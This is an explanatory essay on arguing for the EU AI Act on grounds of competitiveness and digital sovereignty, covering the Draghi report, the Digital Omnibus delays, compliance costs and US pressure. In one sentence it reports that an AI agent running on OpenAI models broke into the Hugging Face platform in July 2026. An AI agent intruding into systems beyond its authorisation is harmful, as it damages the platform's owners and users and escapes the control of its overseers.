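# Arguing for AI Regulation and Safety in Europe on Grounds of Competitiveness and Sovereignty

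## Why advocates changed their arguments after the Draghi report

Supporters of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, have mostly defended it as a protection for people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Since late 2024, many have also argued that AI rules support Europe's competitiveness or its digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to decide which technologies it uses and under what rules, without depending on foreign firms or governments. Both arguments respond to a change in EU leaders' priorities. That change is usually dated to September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, presented a report on the European economy.

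### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The Act's duties grow with the risk that a system poses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which are used where errors can seriously harm people. Examples are software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores loan applicants, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Chatbots and image generators mostly carry transparency duties towards the people who use them or see their output. Most other systems carry no duties.

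The heavier duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, use data that meet quality criteria, keep technical documentation and take the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Deployers, the organisations that use such a system, also have duties, and some must assess its effects on fundamental rights.

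Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. This part of the Act is closest to what AI safety researchers work on, and the later amendments have barely changed it.

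The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, most systems that developers build on their own models, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

### What Draghi wrote and what Draghi said

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi for the report in September 2023, according to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* web page. The reasons included slow productivity growth, energy costs and global competition. Draghi treated competitiveness largely as a matter of productivity, and traced most of the productivity gap with the United States to Europe's weak technology sector.

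The EU trails the United States and China in AI. The Italian news agency ANSA reported that American companies received 61% of worldwide funding for the main AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, reports that since 2017 the United States had produced 73% of foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built, and China 15%. It also reports that the EU attracted $8 billion in AI venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China, and that only 11% of EU firms used AI, against a 2030 target of 75%.

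None of these numbers measures what regulation costs. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a month before the report, and its first bans took effect only in February 2025. The figures alone cannot show that regulation played a part, but it could have, since the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had applied since 2018 and investors may have seen the AI Act coming.

Draghi called the ambitions of the AI Act "commendable" but warned of overlaps and possible inconsistencies with the GDPR, according to Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024). He feared that legal uncertainty would shut European companies out of early AI innovation. The digital technology chapter of his report, the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, recommends simpler rules, particularly for small firms, uniform enforcement of the GDPR,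 an end to overlaps with the AI Act, and a fast review of the main AI rules, for example every three years. It also includes plans for public computing power and for AI in ten industries, from cars to drug discovery. Draghi accepted that there is a trade-off between protection and investment. heise online's *Draghi competition report* summarises the passage as a call for a compromise between stronger safeguards and less stringent requirements.

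Draghi was blunter in his speeches than in the report. When presenting it, he said that "we are killing our companies" with the EU's privacy and AI laws. In a speech a year later, he called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty" and asked the Commission to pause the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*). He also asked for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*).

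Anyone who cites Draghi should know which of these statements they are citing. His 2025 speech does not help defend the high-risk timetable, but it is somewhat useful for defending the rules on general-purpose models, because he also said that the first bans had "landed without major complications" and that the codes of practice and Commission guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what.

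Csernatoni reads the Draghi report as a case for deregulation and disputes that case, arguing that fragmented markets, scarce venture capital and dependence on foreign cloud companies hold Europe back far more than its rules do. The report's funding figures fit this argument fairly well. Csernatoni also concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors whether or not it is accurate, a point advocates tend to leave out.

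### From the Competitiveness Compass to the Digital Omnibus

In January 2025 the Commission turned Draghi's analysis into a five-year roadmap, the *Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (European Commission, 2025). Part of it was industrial policy, including a planned Cloud and AI Development Act listed in the annex, and in June 2026 the Commission followed with a package on technological sovereignty. Another part was simplification, the Commission's word for reducing the burden of EU rules, though critics call much of it deregulation. From February 2025 the Commission proposed about a dozen "omnibus" bills, each amending several laws at once, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026).

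That summer, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, while more than 50 civil society groups opposed reopening the law. Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose laws target American technology companies. The Commission replied with the sovereignty argument, saying that Europe had a "sovereign right" to set rules for business done on its own soil.

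On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The AI part, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), had to become law before 2 August 2026, when most high-risk duties would otherwise start. Legislators therefore separated it from the data part and worked quickly. Parliament backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed in late April 2026 but reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

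The dates below follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the Commission's notices.

| Duty or ban | Applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 (new) |
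| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which made compliance costlier than expected. They also wrote that the amendments would not lower the level of protection. This seems inconsistent with how the delay works, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new units of the same model. The delay therefore gives companies sixteen more months to launch hiring and credit systems that the rules may never cover. Systems meant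 for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Some changes permanently loosened the Act. Employers now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Machinery moved to its own product law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some systems from the high-risk class. Other changes tightened the Act. The new ban applies to developers whose systems are meant to produce the forbidden images, and to those whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The AI Office gained powers to inspect premises and to fine the makers of the AI systems it supervises.

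Few people who wanted lighter rules think they got them. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the high-risk duties are still excessive. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) tells clients that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". It also notes that the data part, which would amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive, the Data Act and the NIS2 cybersecurity law, was still under negotiation when the AI part took effect.

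The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It is unclear how aggressively the office will use these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogue with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves penalties for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*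 (2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had just urged the Commission to use the powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

Two decisions are still open at the end of 2026: how vigorously the AI Office enforces the rules for AI models, and whether the dates for the high-risk rules are postponed again. The people who will make them have spent two years working to a competitiveness agenda.

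### Why an advocate would adapt

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that suggests what the problem is, who is responsible and what to do about it. Nobody disputes that few European companies use AI, but different ways of framing this fact lead to opposite policies. One frame is that the AI Act is killing innovation, so legislators are at fault and should cut it back. Another is that companies and their customers do not yet trust AI, so developers have to show that it is safe and regulators should make them do so.

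Carme Artigas, who had led the Council's negotiations on the AI Act as Spain's AI minister, told a start-up forum in late 2024 that "we are losing the battle of the narrative," Science|Business reported. She called the idea that the Act kills innovation an "absolute lie" and said American interests promote it to discourage investment in Europe and make its start-ups cheaper to buy.

Artigas had helped to write the law, and her reported remarks include no evidence of such a plan. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, agreed that American companies gain from the story but found a "kernel of truth" in it, since the Act could hurt parts of the field. Clark Parsons, who runs the European Startup Network, said AI companies leave for San Francisco because of capital, customers and talent, and added that the tech community sees even light regulation as regulation. Hoos's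 and Parsons's comments support neither the charge that the story is an absolute lie nor the claim that the AI Act is why Europe lags.

At the same forum, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, defended the law on her audience's terms: "You need the regulation to create trust, and that trust will stimulate innovation." Advocates have used this reply ever since.

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, makes the general case for changing arguments in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. The paper starts from the February 2025 summit in Paris, where US vice president JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone sees three options for people who want safety policy when governments show little interest in it.

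One path is to raise political interest by making better arguments to decision-makers or the public. This assumes that they would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone thinks is reasonable up to a point. Another is to take the level of interest as given and develop policies that reduce AI risks while also serving a goal the government already has. Better monitoring of AI capabilities, for instance, helps both a safety agency and a ministry that wants to spot new technologies early. The last path is to prepare proposals and wait for the moment when interest returns, perhaps after an accident. Europe had something like that moment in July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the American AI platform Hugging Face days before the AI Office's new powers began. The Digital SME Alliance, a business association, complained that Europe had stayed silent.

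Whittlestone wants different organisations to work on all three paths at once. Arguing from competitiveness or sovereignty belongs to the second path, and Whittlestone says the policy must then "genuinely" serve that goal as well as safety. Advocates should not, in Whittlestone's view, "shoehorn in" safety measures under false pretences.

The condition is harder to meet in Brussels than in the cases Whittlestone had in mind. Someone designing a new policy can shape it to serve both goals, but advocates defending the AI Act have a finished law and mostly change the reasons they give for it. Their argument therefore depends on whether enforcing the law as it stands makes European firms more competitive or Europe less dependent. If enforcing a particular duty does neither, the argument for that duty is a pretext, even if it persuades its audience.

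## How to argue that AI rules help European firms compete

"Trustworthy AI" is the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. People who call it a competitive advantage may be making one or more of several claims. One European rulebook may cost companies less than 27 national ones. Customers may adopt AI sooner if they trust it. Duties on the developers of large models may save work for the smaller firms that build on those models. Other countries may copy EU standards, which would give European firms a head start. Each claim needs different evidence, but advocates often treat them as one.

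### When a rule gives European firms an edge

The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Its rules therefore give European firms an edge only if those firms can comply more cheaply than their rivals, or if buyers outside Europe value the result. Small firms are at a disadvantage because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size.

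A hypothetical firm with sales of €10 million and a profit margin of 20% spends €200,000 on compliance. Each extra euro of sales brings in 20 cents of profit, so the firm needs €1 million in extra sales, or 10% of its current sales, to cover that cost. A rival with sales of €1 billion and the same margin and compliance cost also needs €1 million in extra sales, which is only 0.1% of its current sales.

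The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Software costs little to copy, so the margin on extra sales may be higher than 20%. At 50%, the small firm needs only €400,000 in extra sales. If the €200,000 is a one-off cost spread over four years, the firm needs €250,000 a year at the 20% margin. Sales to customers it would otherwise have lost count as extra sales too. But customers have to buy because the firm complies, and if every rival also complies, they can get a compliant product from any of those rivals.

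This arithmetic is about companies that sell AI. If competitiveness means productivity, as it mostly does for Draghi, the rules could help Europe by leading hospitals, banks and factories to adopt useful AI sooner, even if no AI company profited. Advocates should say which kind of competitiveness they mean.

### What compliance costs, and the case for lighter rules

The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody has measured their cost and the figures in circulation are projections. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, the internal procedures that keep its products within the rules, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS restated these numbers because the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had written of costs of up to €400,000 for a single high-risk product.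 CEPS replied that only a company with no such system pays the full amount, and that later products cost less.

Business groups use higher figures. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who runs the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, puts the initial cost for a company of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. She says this could take up to 40% of a smaller firm's profits. The €600,000 figure appears to be the sum of three items from a German AI Association study, one of which is an *annual* operating cost of €300,000. The €320,000 figure comes from the 2021 study behind the Commission's impact assessment, so CEPS's caveat probably applies to it. The caveat matters for the medical device makers Bonefeld-Dahl wants to protect, since EU law already requires them to run a quality management system.

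The best parts of the business case do not depend on these numbers, so correcting the numbers does not answer it. Makers of machines and medical devices already work under strict safety laws, and Bonefeld-Dahl sees no sign of harm from AI in their products that would justify another set of rules. The rules also overlap. CCIA Europe's *Moving beyond surface-level simplification of the EU digital rulebook* (2026), a trade association's submission to the Commission, points out that one automated decision system can need a data protection assessment under the GDPR, a fundamental rights assessment under the AI Act and a report under the law on platform work, all covering much the same risks. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that small firms often have no one who can interpret such requirements. EPICENTER's *EU Digital Omnibus*, from a network of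 free-market think tanks, concludes that tidying the rules is not enough and that legislators should test whether each one is necessary.

The largest loss may come from products that companies never build, which compliance budgets don't count. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but dropped the project after looking at the documentation, bias evidence, security testing and monitoring that the AI Act would require. Technology Industries of Finland, an industry association, likewise ranks delayed deployment above legal uncertainty and compliance costs.

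The camera also shows why high-risk rules exist, since a worker could be hurt if it mistook a person for a fox. The anecdote cannot show whether the AI Act would have made the camera safer than machinery law alone. Legislators partly sided with the industry when they moved machinery out of the Act.

They also delayed the high-risk duties, but ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), written for app developers, notes that a later deadline does not reduce the eventual cost of compliance. A defender of the Act can agree and ask for finished standards and practical help instead of another delay.

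Official estimates of savings deserve as much suspicion as industry's estimates of costs. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promises up to €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029. A Commission staff paper published by the Council of the EU shows how officials arrive at such figures. For one change to cloud contracts, they assumed that renegotiating a contract takes 105 hours and costs about €10,160, then multiplied that cost by 100,000 contracts to get savings of €1 billion.

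### One rulebook instead of 27

Technopolis Group, a consultancy that works with the AI Office, calls the EU's single rulebook "a structural advantage" and contrasts it with more than 35 AI-related acts in American states. The comparison is useful because it suggests that without an EU law, companies might face differing national laws rather than no law at all.

Whether companies save money depends on how uniformly national authorities apply the rules, and experience with the GDPR is discouraging. The Centre for European Reform's *Making the EU's digital regulatory reset count* agrees that one common rule is better than 27 national ones, but finds that authorities interpret the GDPR differently across member states and sometimes within them. Nestoras (2026) writes in *Competitiveness the European Way*, a report for the liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, that for small firms the single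 market in AI often resembles "a collection of adjacent national markets". This is a qualitative judgement, not a measured cost, but it is consistent with businesses' complaints.

CCIA Europe fears that companies will have to repeat their AI Act assessments in each country. Legally, they should not have to, because a product with the CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules, can be sold throughout the EU. But until the Act's duties begin, no one can check how authorities will behave.

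The claim that AI rules help European firms compete is easiest to defend for general-purpose models, because one body, the AI Office, supervises them. The Centre for European Reform would go further and move enforcement of digital rules from national authorities to EU agencies. An advocate who wants a stronger AI Office can therefore argue on single-market grounds and cite businesses' complaints about fragmentation.

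### Whether trust raises adoption

Lucilla Sioli's claim that regulation creates trust and trust creates innovation is probably the most popular of these arguments, and it has the weakest direct evidence. Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues are sympathetic to it in their market analysis for the Big Data Value Association, *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* (2025), and write of a "first-mover" advantage for European firms. But they call the outcome "uncertain" and say that no independent data exist on the growth of trustworthy AI. They cite a global market for AI governance tools worth about $2.1 billion in 2023, but attribute Europe's share largely to companies preparing for the AI Act. Software purchases made to comply with a law don't show whether customers pay more for trustworthy products.

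AI adoption has also risen without the high-risk rules. Among EU companies with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 8.0% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024, according to Eurostat figures that Byrne and colleagues report. Nestoras writes that small firms adopt AI when it raises productivity, cuts costs or opens new markets, and lists skills, finance, uncertain returns and complex regulation among the obstacles, but not distrust of the technology.

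The GDPR is the closest thing to a test, since its supporters also expected it to build trust. The Centre for European Reform cites a review by the Swedish National Board of Trade, which found that after the GDPR the profit margins of data-intensive EU firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than those of American counterparts. Website page views and revenue fell, the law hurt apps, and venture capital for technology firms declined.

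These results need some care. Part of the fall in page views may be a fall in recorded visits, because people who refuse cookies can drop out of a website's statistics. American and European firms also differed in other ways during those years. The GDPR covers almost every company with customers, while the AI Act's heavier duties cover far fewer. Still, in these figures, any gain in trust was too small to outweigh the costs. However, BEUC's *Privacy that powers the European data economy* presents a study by the consultancy Assembly Research as evidence that strong GDPR enforcement is "an economic asset for companies, not a burden". BEUC is a consumer organisation that campaigns for such enforcement, so a sceptical official will want to see the study's estimates.

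Technopolis Group makes a narrower argument that is easier to defend. It argues that early compliance spares companies from having to pause a system, fight over it in court or rebuild it after launch. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, which cannot easily switch a system off once they depend on it. Technopolis gives no figures for how often companies face these problems.

### Duties on model developers

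A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model cannot easily find out how the developer trained the model or test it for dangerous behaviour. The developer can document the training and run the tests once for all its customers. The AI Act requires documentation that includes information for these customers.

The cost of compliance for developers looks small. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated it at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital cost of building a model. The estimate used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a second external evaluation after a failed first one. But it was based on Parliament's draft, which differs from the final law.

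This is the most promising of the four claims because American companies develop most of the leading models and so bear most of the cost of the duty, while many European firms are customers who receive the information.

Several things could undo the benefit. A developer may raise its prices or keep its models out of the EU. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* mentions that Meta declined to release an advanced model there, citing regulatory uncertainty. A European firm with a high-risk product still has its own duties, however good the developer's documents are. CCIA Europe warns that a company may itself become a provider if it fine-tunes a system, meaning it trains the system further for its own purposes. It also says that the computing threshold for systemic-risk models, 10²⁵ operations, now covers ordinary commercial models.

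Bonefeld-Dahl gives the example of a carmaker whose employees generate 300 new apps a week, each of which might count as a new generative AI model. That seems mistaken for ordinary apps, since using a model does not create another one, but the worry about fine-tuning is reasonable. Nobody has measured how much work model developers' duties save their customers. A survey of European firms that build on these models would help advocates more than further statements about trust.

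### Whether EU standards spread abroad

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to other countries because firms find it easier to follow them everywhere or governments find it easier to adopt them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it in 2012, and the GDPR became the standard example. Many multinationals extended their European privacy practices to other markets, and many governments wrote similar laws.

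Mok thinks the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, is weaker for AI (*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a chapter for the European Liberal Forum). Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order on his first day back in office, and China promotes its own plan for global AI governance. Many governments want national models trained on their own languages, and Europeans themselves now doubt the AI Act.

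The Centre for European Reform doubts that the effect was ever as strong as people in Brussels believe. The EU has made only 16 adequacy decisions, which recognise another jurisdiction's data protection as good enough for data to flow there. Only eight remain after excluding European microstates, members of the European Economic Area and overseas dependencies. This count understates the GDPR's influence, because a country can copy much of the law without obtaining a decision, but companies get easier transfers only with a decision.

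Even a strong Brussels effect would help European firms less than advocates suggest. If Japan adopted the AI Act's requirements, a German company could sell there without complying twice, but so could an American one that already sells in Europe. Any head start for European firms would last only until others caught up. Asking for common standards with particular trading partners is more concrete, and the Centre for European Reform suggests Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Mok similarly wants Europe to work on global standards instead of waiting for its market to spread them.

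### What EU policymakers make of the word "competitiveness"

*Framing competitiveness* (Gater and Hofmann, 2025), a study for the ZOE Institute for Future-fit Economies, is the best available test of this language, though it is small and not about AI. Gater and Hofmann looked for ways to build agreement that an economy stays competitive in the long run only if it also meets social and environmental goals. They first analysed more than 60 articles, press releases and blogs, and chose the words and images they thought most promising. In February and March 2025 they held 24 anonymous half-hour interviews with people who shape EU policy, from the EU institutions, think tanks, trade unions, industry associations, consultancies and NGOs. They drew seven recommendations from the interviews.

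| Recommendation | What interviewees said |
|---|---|
| Define competitiveness | Their definitions had very little in common, and some called it a buzzword |
| Always make it long-term | They agreed that it takes time; several said quick fixes could backfire |
| Add a clear, positive adjective | "Long-term", "sustainable" and "fair" did well; "mission-driven" puzzled many |
| Be cautious with "European leadership" | Reactions were mixed, and some heard wishful thinking or neo-colonialism |
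| Use images of team sports | They liked a rowing crew better than a sprint or a game of chess |
| Put women forward | Several found it refreshing, and images of women winning prompted more talk of collaboration |
| Respect others' past work | Commission staff said the subject had been extremely relevant to them all along |

Race imagery did badly because it suggested that only one competitor could win, that the contest was nearly over, or that standards would fall. Sprinting even made some people think of doping. Calls for European leadership worked better when they were specific, for instance about labour standards, and people who worked on innovation and future technologies were happy to use them in their own fields. These results make "winning the AI race" and "global leader in trustworthy AI" risky phrases outside technology circles. Statements about playing by the rules did well, especially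 on decent work and fair wages.

Gater and Hofmann also warn that talk of competitiveness can weaken other values that societies need. They advise opening with a positive vision based on solidarity, cooperation and mutual aid, and bringing in competitiveness afterwards. Organisations with more credibility on their own topics, they write, need not talk about competitiveness at all. The interviews did not measure whether such talk weakens other values, or whether opening with a positive vision helps. They also did not test whether anyone changed their mind, and an interviewee who likes the word "fair" may still vote to delay a law. The sample was 24 people chosen from groups among whom the institute hoped to build consensus, so the results are best treated as advice on wording.

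### From slogan to argument

Before using an economic claim about the AI Act, an advocate should be able to say who gains, how, over what period and on what evidence. Technopolis Group's claim that "A single rulebook is not an obstacle; it is a structural advantage" is a typical one to practise on.

It does not name anyone who benefits. A company that sells in one country gains little, so a better subject is a small firm that sells hiring software in several. Next comes the mechanism: "A small firm can assess its hiring software once and sell it in all 27 EU countries." The high-risk duties give the period, which starts in December 2027. The evidence is the awkward part, because national authorities have interpreted the GDPR in different ways. Admitting this turns the boast into a request:

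"From December 2027, a small firm should be able to assess its hiring software once and sell it in all 27 EU countries. EU countries have interpreted the GDPR differently, which has cost companies money, so their governments should agree on one interpretation of the AI Act before then."

This is longer and less stirring, but people can check later whether it came true. American firms would benefit as well, though a small company gains more from avoiding a repeated fixed cost. Business groups could support the request, since one of them, CCIA Europe, asks for EU-wide recognition of assessments. An advocate who cannot supply one of the four answers would do better to present the claim as a hope or drop it. At present, the general claim that the AI Act will raise adoption lacks at least one of those answers.

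In September 2026, the technology strategist Robin Berjon published a longer argument of this kind, *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, about the data part of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament had at one point paused talks on that part because of a split in the EPP, its largest group, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. Berjon starts by conceding that EU rules have become complex faster than they have delivered value, and also praises two of the Commission's proposals, which would reduce cookie banners and let people's software send their privacy choices automatically.

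The objections are to other changes, including a narrower definition of personal data and new legal grounds for using data to train AI. Berjon says these would mostly benefit large foreign companies at the expense of smaller European challengers, because the new wording creates legal uncertainty that only companies with big legal departments can absorb. Berjon adds that the changes would bring most European businesses little real simplification and would weaken protection against surveillance and manipulation. They would also harm security, because advertising data that no longer counted as personal could help hostile states track soldiers and politicians. *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), from the think tank Bruegel, partly supports this criticism. It calls for more ambitious reform, but also finds that the proposals create new inconsistencies.

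Berjon's numbers are less persuasive. Citing the Commission, Berjon puts the administrative savings from all the omnibus bills at under €12 billion a year, or about 0.07% of EU GDP, and says this cannot justify changing a fundamental-rights law. The €3.3 billion annual cost that DIGITALEUROPE attributes to the AI Act is about 0.02% of GDP. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the Act for Europe's slow growth, but a cost that is tiny for the EU economy can still put a firm of 50 people out of business. Berjon also credits the GDPR with giving European businesses a reliable environment. Critics will answer with the figures on profit margins and venture capital, so an advocate using this argument needs a reply.

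## How to argue that AI rules protect European sovereignty

The sovereignty argument needs fewer numbers than the economic one, but people use "digital sovereignty" to mean at least three things. It can mean that Europe makes and enforces its own rules, that Europeans own the technology, or that users can switch suppliers. Only the first gives a direct reason to enforce the AI Act.

### Rules, ownership and the freedom to switch

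| Meaning | Typical policies | What enforcing the AI Act contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Making and enforcing one's own rules | Well-staffed regulators, investigations, fines | Enforcement is this kind of sovereignty in practice |
| Owning the technology | Subsidies, public computing centres, preference for European suppliers | Nothing directly, since European developers must comply too |
| Being able to switch supplier | Common technical standards, backup models, contracts that are easy to leave | A little, since documentation helps buyers compare models; but if a developer withdraws a model, they have fewer to choose from |

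In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off foreign access to two of its advanced models, according to *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026). Many Europeans took this as a warning, and the Oxford Internet Institute concluded that Europe must protect its ability to choose a technology at all. The order was a reason to want a European model or a spare supplier, but not a reason to enforce the AI Act, because the AI Office cannot make a company supply a model that its own government has forbidden it to export.

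European ownership does not guarantee independence either. Kaltheuner and Saari describe Lovable, a Swedish company worth $6.6 billion, whose customers build websites and apps by chatting with an AI. Lovable sends their requests to models made by Anthropic and Google. In April 2026, images posted online appeared to show Anthropic working on a similar app builder. Anthropic can raise the prices Lovable pays, and it may also become a competitor. Lovable could switch to a model that anyone can download and run, but Kaltheuner and Saari note that only a few laboratories release the largest such models.

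### The argument for enforcing the rules

Put in order, the rule-making argument has five steps:

1. The EU's Parliament and member governments adopted the AI Act.
2. The Act binds every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and most leading developers are American.
3. The US government has pressed the EU not to apply its digital rules to American companies.
4. If the EU holds back for that reason, Washington is deciding which rules apply in Europe.
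5. The AI Office should therefore have the staff to enforce the Act, and should decide each case on its merits.

The words "for that reason" limit the argument. A parliament that repeals its own law because the law works badly is also exercising sovereignty. The argument therefore shows only that foreign threats are a bad reason to drop a duty, not that the EU should keep any particular one. An advocate has to argue separately that the duty makes people safer.

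AI safety organisations use parts of this argument. *AI Preparedness*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), says Europe can shape how AI develops instead of "merely responding to technologies and rules developed elsewhere". One of its proposals is to promote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as a global safety baseline. The code sets out how developers can comply with the Act. This is a rule-making argument for the part of the law closest to AI safety, although CFG puts the proposal under global leadership, and its "digital sovereignty" chapter covers cyber defence, semiconductors and a secure European data centre.

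### What the United States has done

The most direct evidence about the AI Act is a letter that the US mission to the EU sent to the Commission and several European governments in April 2025. The mission wrote that the code of practice should not be adopted in its current form (Bertuzzi and Whitford, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, 2025). It also called the code "excessively burdensome" (Agence Europe, *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*). The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook*, 2025).

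The letter did not stop the code. An AI Office official said American companies seemed no less willing to engage with it than before Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic later signed. Meta refused, saying the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", The Express Tribune reported. It is harder to tell whether pressure weakened the text. Fortune (2025) reported that a month before the letter, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act already feared the Commission was considering weakening some rules in response to American lobbying.

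Washington has pressed much harder on other laws, mainly the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and transparency on online platforms. *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, gives the broadest account. Velliet analysed posts on X in which US officials and members of Congress criticised European digital rules between January 2025 and February 2026, and found that more than 60% raised censorship or free speech. In December 2025 the State Department barred former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against disinformation and online hate from entering the country. Republicans in Congress published the names and email addresses of Commission staff who enforce digital rules.

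The threats continued in 2026, but most concerned laws other than the AI Act. In July, members of Congress asked Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms treat competitors and users (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days later, Trump announced an investigation over EU fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). He also threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In October, the administration repeated that it would not lower steel tariffs unless the EU softened enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

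An advocate who writes that Washington is using tariffs to kill the AI Act therefore goes beyond the evidence. The letter was ordinary diplomacy, which governments often use against each other's laws. The tariffs and entry bans are closer to coercion, but their stated targets are mostly platform rules and taxes. Some threats are broad enough to include AI. Trump has threatened to restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that regulate or tax American technology companies, and TechSpot reports that Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, warned that Europe needs American AI hardware and "can't overregulate". A defensible sentence would be: "The US government asked the EU not to adopt its code for AI developers, and has since threatened tariffs over other digital laws."

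It is also hard to show that American pressure delayed the high-risk rules, because European companies wanted a delay too and the technical standards were late. EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* (2026), a statement by ten American organisations, acknowledges that its signatories cannot know the Commission's motives. It argues more convincingly that US leaders treated the EU's simplification of its laws as an admission that they stifle innovation, so the change strengthened the critics it might have been expected to calm.

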